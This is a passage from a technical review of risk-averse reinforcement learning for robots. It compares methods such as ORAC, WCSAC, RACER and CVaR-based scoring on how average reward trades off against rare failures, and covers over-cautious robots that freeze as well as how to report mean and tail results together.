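Their remedy, ORAC (optimistic risk-averse actor-critic), trains several critics and uses their disagreement to guide exploration. While collecting data, the agent adds a multiple of the disagreement to its reward estimate and subtracts a multiple of it from its cost estimate, which encourages it to try unfamiliar actions. The policy it trains for later use stays risk-averse. ORAC found the long path in 18 of 20 runs, compared with nine of 20 for WCSAC, so WCSAC could have earned much of its lost reward without giving up safety. McCarthy and colleagues do not claim that the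 exploration itself is safe, which limits the method's use on a robot that learns in the real world.

They also measured the trade-off on two navigation tasks and on a simulated building that has to stay comfortable through power cuts. Each cell gives the mean reward, then the mean safety cost.

| Task | Cost limit | SAC-Lagrangian (limits the average) | WCSAC | ORAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a goal, α = 0.25 | 10 | 35.1 / 15.5 | 32.1 / 3.9 | 32.8 / 3.9 |
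| Pressing buttons, α = 0.25 | 10 | 14.6 / 19.7 | 10.1 / 4.7 | 11.2 / 4.7 |
| Heating and cooling a building, α = 0.05 | 720 | −606 / 773 | −1,418 / 623 | −1,299 / 630 |

In the first task, ORAC earned 7% less reward than SAC-Lagrangian and cut the constraint cost by three quarters. In the building task, it incurred more than twice the penalty for drawing electricity from the grid. These gaps probably overstate the reward lost by limiting tail risk, because SAC-Lagrangian exceeded even its average limit in all three tasks, and part of the lost reward comes from obeying any limit.

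Giving up average performance for caution also does not guarantee better results in an emergency. During power cuts in the building example, WCSAC left a slightly larger share of energy demand unmet than the risk-neutral controller did, 0.66 against 0.61.

A well-chosen risk measure can limit the loss in average performance by changing only the dangerous part of the behaviour. In *Mini-Batch Risk-Averse Deep Q-Learning* (2026), a simulated underwater robot receives a larger penalty for moving when it carries a larger payload, so its worst outcomes come from long journeys with a full load. The risk-averse policy makes a few extra visits to a transmission point and spends less time fully loaded. The paper contrasts this with a fixed threshold tuned on one instance of the task, which is conservative but cannot adapt to where the risk is.

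### When caution is free

In the noisy-region tasks, a cautious policy usually loses little or no average return, and in most of the damage-penalty tasks it also has the highest average return. Granados and Pacheco report that their risk-averse agents matched the baselines' average returns on the noisy tracks, but all three baselines were also risk-averse, so the comparison could not show whether risk aversion lowers average returns.

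Good results on such tasks therefore don't show that caution will preserve performance on a machine whose speed is both useful and dangerous. On flat ground, where none of the policies failed, Zeng and Dixit's real Go2 robot earned 1.35 points per second with ordinary PPO, 1.31 with the policy trained at $\alpha = 0.25$, and 1.05 at $\alpha = 0.05$. The mildly cautious policy earned 3% less than PPO and the very cautious one earned 22% less, although there were no failures for either to prevent.

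### When caution raises the mean

A cautious policy cannot have a higher mean return than a policy that exactly maximises mean return. If risk-averse training produces the higher mean, the risk-neutral algorithm must have failed to find the maximum, and we need to explain why caution made learning easier.

Armengol Urpí and colleagues suggest that cautious robots collect more reward partly because they fall later. Their hopper data support this. O-RAAC earned slightly less per step than its risk-neutral counterpart (2.97 against 3.06 points with medium data, and 2.80 against 2.92 with expert data), but its episodes lasted 39% and 84% longer, which accounts for its whole lead in total reward. Episode length can't explain the half-cheetah result, where O-RAAC's mean reward with expert data was 17% higher even though every episode lasts 200 steps.

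Stachowicz and Levine, whose risk-averse car ended up faster than its rivals, offer another explanation. They suggest that crashes are outliers that distort a critic trained on squared error, and that a critic with fewer crashes to fit can use more of its capacity for ordinary driving. They did not test this hypothesis separately. Their ablations give it little support, since on bumpy ground the two reduced versions of RACER rolled over at least 50% more often than the full method but ended up just as fast.

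The third explanation is that pessimism helps where data are scarce, because CVaR lowers its estimates for overestimated actions if their predicted returns are also more spread out. Armengol Urpí and colleagues note that the benefit seemed greatest with expert recordings, which cover a narrow range of behaviour. O-RAAC had a higher mean than BEAR on all three expert datasets but on only one of the three medium ones. The two methods differ in several ways, so this is only weak evidence about the objective.

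A more controlled test comes from Kang and Kwon (2026), in *Variance-Averse n-Step Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sparse Long-Horizon Environments*. Their agent learns from recordings that mix good and bad behaviour. It proposes several actions, predicts a histogram of returns for each, and takes the action with the best score. The score is an average in which a return $z_i$ with predicted probability $p_i$ gets a weight proportional to

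$$p_i\,\big(1 - C(z_i)\big)^{\delta},$$

where $C(z_i)$ is the probability of a return no higher than $z_i$. At $\delta = 0$ the score is the mean. For a finely divided histogram, $\delta = 1$ gives roughly the expected return of the worse of two independent runs, and $\delta = 2$ that of the worst of three.

Kang and Kwon changed only this scoring rule in the algorithm. A simulated humanoid reached its goal in a large maze in 77% of episodes using the mean and in 87% using $\delta = 2$. This is good evidence that mild caution can improve average success when an agent learns from uneven recordings, but not that it prevents rare accidents, because most of these tasks are deterministic and the spread in returns comes mainly from the mixture of behaviours in the data. Kang and Kwon acknowledge that in a world with much real randomness, the same rule could make a policy more conservative than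 necessary.

Pessimism about missing knowledge also has the advantage that the resulting loss in average performance can shrink over time. *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies a risk measure to uncertainty about how the environment works. The resulting value is on average below the true one, and the gap grows with risk aversion and shrinks as data accumulate. By contrast, the speed-limit car's hazard is aleatoric, meaning it comes from chance rather than missing knowledge, so the 10-point loss remains however much the car drives.

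### Choosing the risk level

Mild caution can help learning, but the benefit disappears quickly as caution increases. Stachowicz and Levine trained RACER at a range of risk levels. Training on the worst tenth of predicted returns produced a faster car than risk-neutral training, with far fewer failures. When they trained on the worst twentieth or less, speed dropped dramatically.

RACER's critic learns a histogram and does not minimise squared error, even at the risk-neutral setting in this sweep, so the effect of outliers on squared error cannot explain why optimising for the worst tenth of outcomes beat optimising for the mean. Caution may still have helped by reducing crashes, which could have given the car better training data.

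Kang and Kwon found a similar peak. The table gives the percentage of episodes in which the robot reached its goal, averaged over five training runs.

| δ | Score is roughly the expected | Ant, giant maze | Ant, large maze, exploratory data | Humanoid, large maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | mean | 44 | 82 | 78 |
| 1 | worse of 2 runs | 54 | 90 | 82 |
| 2 | worst of 3 | 58 | 94 | 87 |
| 3 | worst of 4 | 30 | 91 | 83 |
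| 4 | worst of 5 | 30 | 65 | 82 |
| 5 | worst of 6 | 32 | 0 | 83 |
| 10 | worst of 11 | 30 | 0 | 85 |

A setting that stops the ant completely barely lowers the humanoid's performance. CVaR's effects were just as uneven, even though Kang and Kwon chose the best risk level for each task. It raised the humanoid's success rate from 77% to 83% but cut the ant's rate with exploratory data from 84% to 2%. One likely reason is the blindness to success that Greenberg and colleagues described. If most of the recorded runs miss the goal, the worst predicted returns look the same for every action.

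No single risk level suits every machine. An engineer can train policies at several levels, discard any that another beats on both the mean and the tail, and choose among the rest by deciding how much average performance to give up for fewer failures. Very small values of $\alpha$ need particular care because the critic has little data about the extreme tail. *Actor-Critic Algorithm for Dynamic Expectile and CVaR* notes that strong risk aversion can also hinder exploration and slow learning.

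### Letting the robot choose

Zeng and Dixit postpone the decision until the robot is in use. They treat the choice among their CVaR-constrained policies and PPO as a bandit problem. The name comes from a gambler who has to find the best of several slot machines by playing them. Each short trial runs one policy and records its total reward. The algorithm then computes an optimistic estimate for each policy $k$,

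$$U_k = \hat\mu_k + \sqrt{\frac{2\,\hat v_k \ln(3/\delta_e)}{N_k}} + \frac{3R\,\ln(3/\delta_e)}{N_k},$$

and runs the policy with the highest one. Here $\hat\mu_k$ and $\hat v_k$ are the mean and variance of the rewards so far, $N_k$ is the number of trials, $R$ is the range of possible rewards, and $\delta_e$ is an error probability that shrinks over time. The last two terms are large for policies with few trials, which makes the robot try each one before settling.

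The real Go2 chose among PPO, $\alpha = 0.25$ and $\alpha = 0.05$ in seven trials on each kind of ground. After 5,000 time steps (about two minutes), it always chose PPO on flat ground and $\alpha = 0.25$ on the ramp. Both choices make sense, since nothing failed on flat ground and $\alpha = 0.25$ had the highest success rate on the ramp.

By the end, the selector never chose $\alpha = 0.05$ on turf with hidden cones. It chose $\alpha = 0.25$ (53% of the time) or PPO (47%). Based on the success rates that Zeng and Dixit measured for each policy separately, that mixture would succeed about 58% of the time, compared with 85% for $\alpha = 0.05$. The selector would therefore nearly triple the failure rate, from 15% to 42%, while earning about 10% more reward per second.

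The formula makes this worse by adding a bonus for variance, which favours erratic policies for the first few trials. If rewards per second followed a normal distribution with the means and spreads that Zeng and Dixit report, the worst tenth of results on turf would average 0.78 for $\alpha = 0.05$, 0.58 for $\alpha = 0.25$ and 0.32 for PPO. A selector that ranked policies by this average would have kept the most cautious policy ($\alpha = 0.05$) on turf and still chosen $\alpha = 0.25$ on the ramp.

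Even that change would not protect against rare failures, because no selector can respond to a fall that is missing from its data. A policy that falls once an hour has a 97% chance of getting through two minutes upright. A recorded fall might still not change the decision. On flat ground, PPO earned 0.30 points per second more than the cautious policy ($\alpha = 0.05$), or 1,080 points an hour, so an hourly fall would have to reduce PPO's reward by more than that for the cautious policy to score higher. Zeng and Dixit's reward penalises tilting but has no separate term for damage.

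The method is useful for choosing the policy that works best on a given terrain when all the candidates have already passed a safety test. Zeng and Dixit describe accounting for risk in the selection itself as an open problem.

### Robots that stop moving

At the extreme, over-caution can lead a robot to avoid failure by doing nothing. When Zeng and Dixit commanded their robot to walk at 1 metre per second, the $\alpha = 0.05$ policy stopped advancing on the ramp, and also when a foot got caught in a hidden cone. In Stachowicz and Levine's half-cheetah task, WCSAC flipped over only 14 times during training, compared with 152 for ordinary SAC, but its final speed was 0.03, against 7.67 for SAC. RACER flipped about as rarely as WCSAC and reached 9.61, so the robot did not have to stand still to avoid flipping.

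A risk-neutral agent can also become too cautious to complete its task. In *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning*, Mani, Mai and colleagues (2025) trained an ordinary DQN agent to cross a grid-world island without entering the water. Early penalties led it to give every cell a low value. It learned to move back and forth between two or three cells near the start until the 100-step limit, and did not reliably reach the goal. When Mani and colleagues added the distance to the nearest water to its observations, the agent could tell risky cells from safe ones and learned the task. When no such measurement is available, their method trains a second network to predict how many steps away the nearest danger is.

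They also trained a simulated robot hand to turn a pen without dropping it. The hand became more conservative as they tightened the limit on drops, and at one drop per 100 episodes it did not move at all. Even that failure rate would be far too high for most physical machines. A skilled hand might still be able to meet the limit, but this algorithm settled on staying still before finding a way to do so.

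Pessimism does not guarantee fewer accidents. *COP-Q* (2026) counts falls over 1,000 test episodes for simulated walking robots. Methods with overly conservative critics learned slowly. Robots trained with a method that applied pessimism only to a single score combining reward and safety fell more often than those trained with COP-Q, which corrects excessive pessimism during learning. The difference was clearest for the humanoid and the hopper.

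Standing still can also be dangerous. *Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments* (2026), a survey, describes the "freezing robot" problem, in which a robot surrounded by people stops because every nearby action looks risky. The stopped robot may then block the people it was trying to avoid. In one remedy, the robot predicts where pedestrians will walk, marks the areas where it would probably get stuck, and adjusts its speed to avoid entering them.

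### Reporting the mean and the tail together

A safety figure needs a performance figure beside it because an agent can avoid failures by doing nothing. In the speed-limit task, a parked car never breaks the limit, but it loses 4,000 points over the 400 steps it has to arrive.

| Policy | Mean return | Mean of worst tenth | Speeding penalties per run | Steps to arrive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full throttle | 80 | 16 | 2.4 | 23 |
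| Best drive within the limit | 70 | 70 | 0 | 30 |
| Trained cautious policy | 48 | 48 | 0 | about 32 |
| Parked | −4,000 | −4,000 | 0 | never |

(As with full throttle, the step count for the trained policy is one lower than the paper's.)

Neither the penalty count nor the variance distinguishes the last three policies, since the variance is zero for all three. Full throttle looks best on the mean alone. Looking at both the mean and the worst tenth makes the best legal drive stand out and shows that the trained policy could improve.

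On harder tasks nobody knows the best safe policy, but an experimenter can still train the same algorithm at $\alpha = 1$ for comparison, to show what the risk setting changed. Including a policy that does nothing shows how much of the safety record can be matched without any skill. Plotting failures against performance for every risk level, as Stachowicz and Levine did, also helps, because reporting only one level can hide a steep drop at a nearby one.

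Returns can still obscure falls, refusals and completed tasks, so the report should count each separately. It should give failures per kilometre or per completed delivery as well as per hour, because a robot that stands idle half the time would appear twice as safe on the hourly rate alone.
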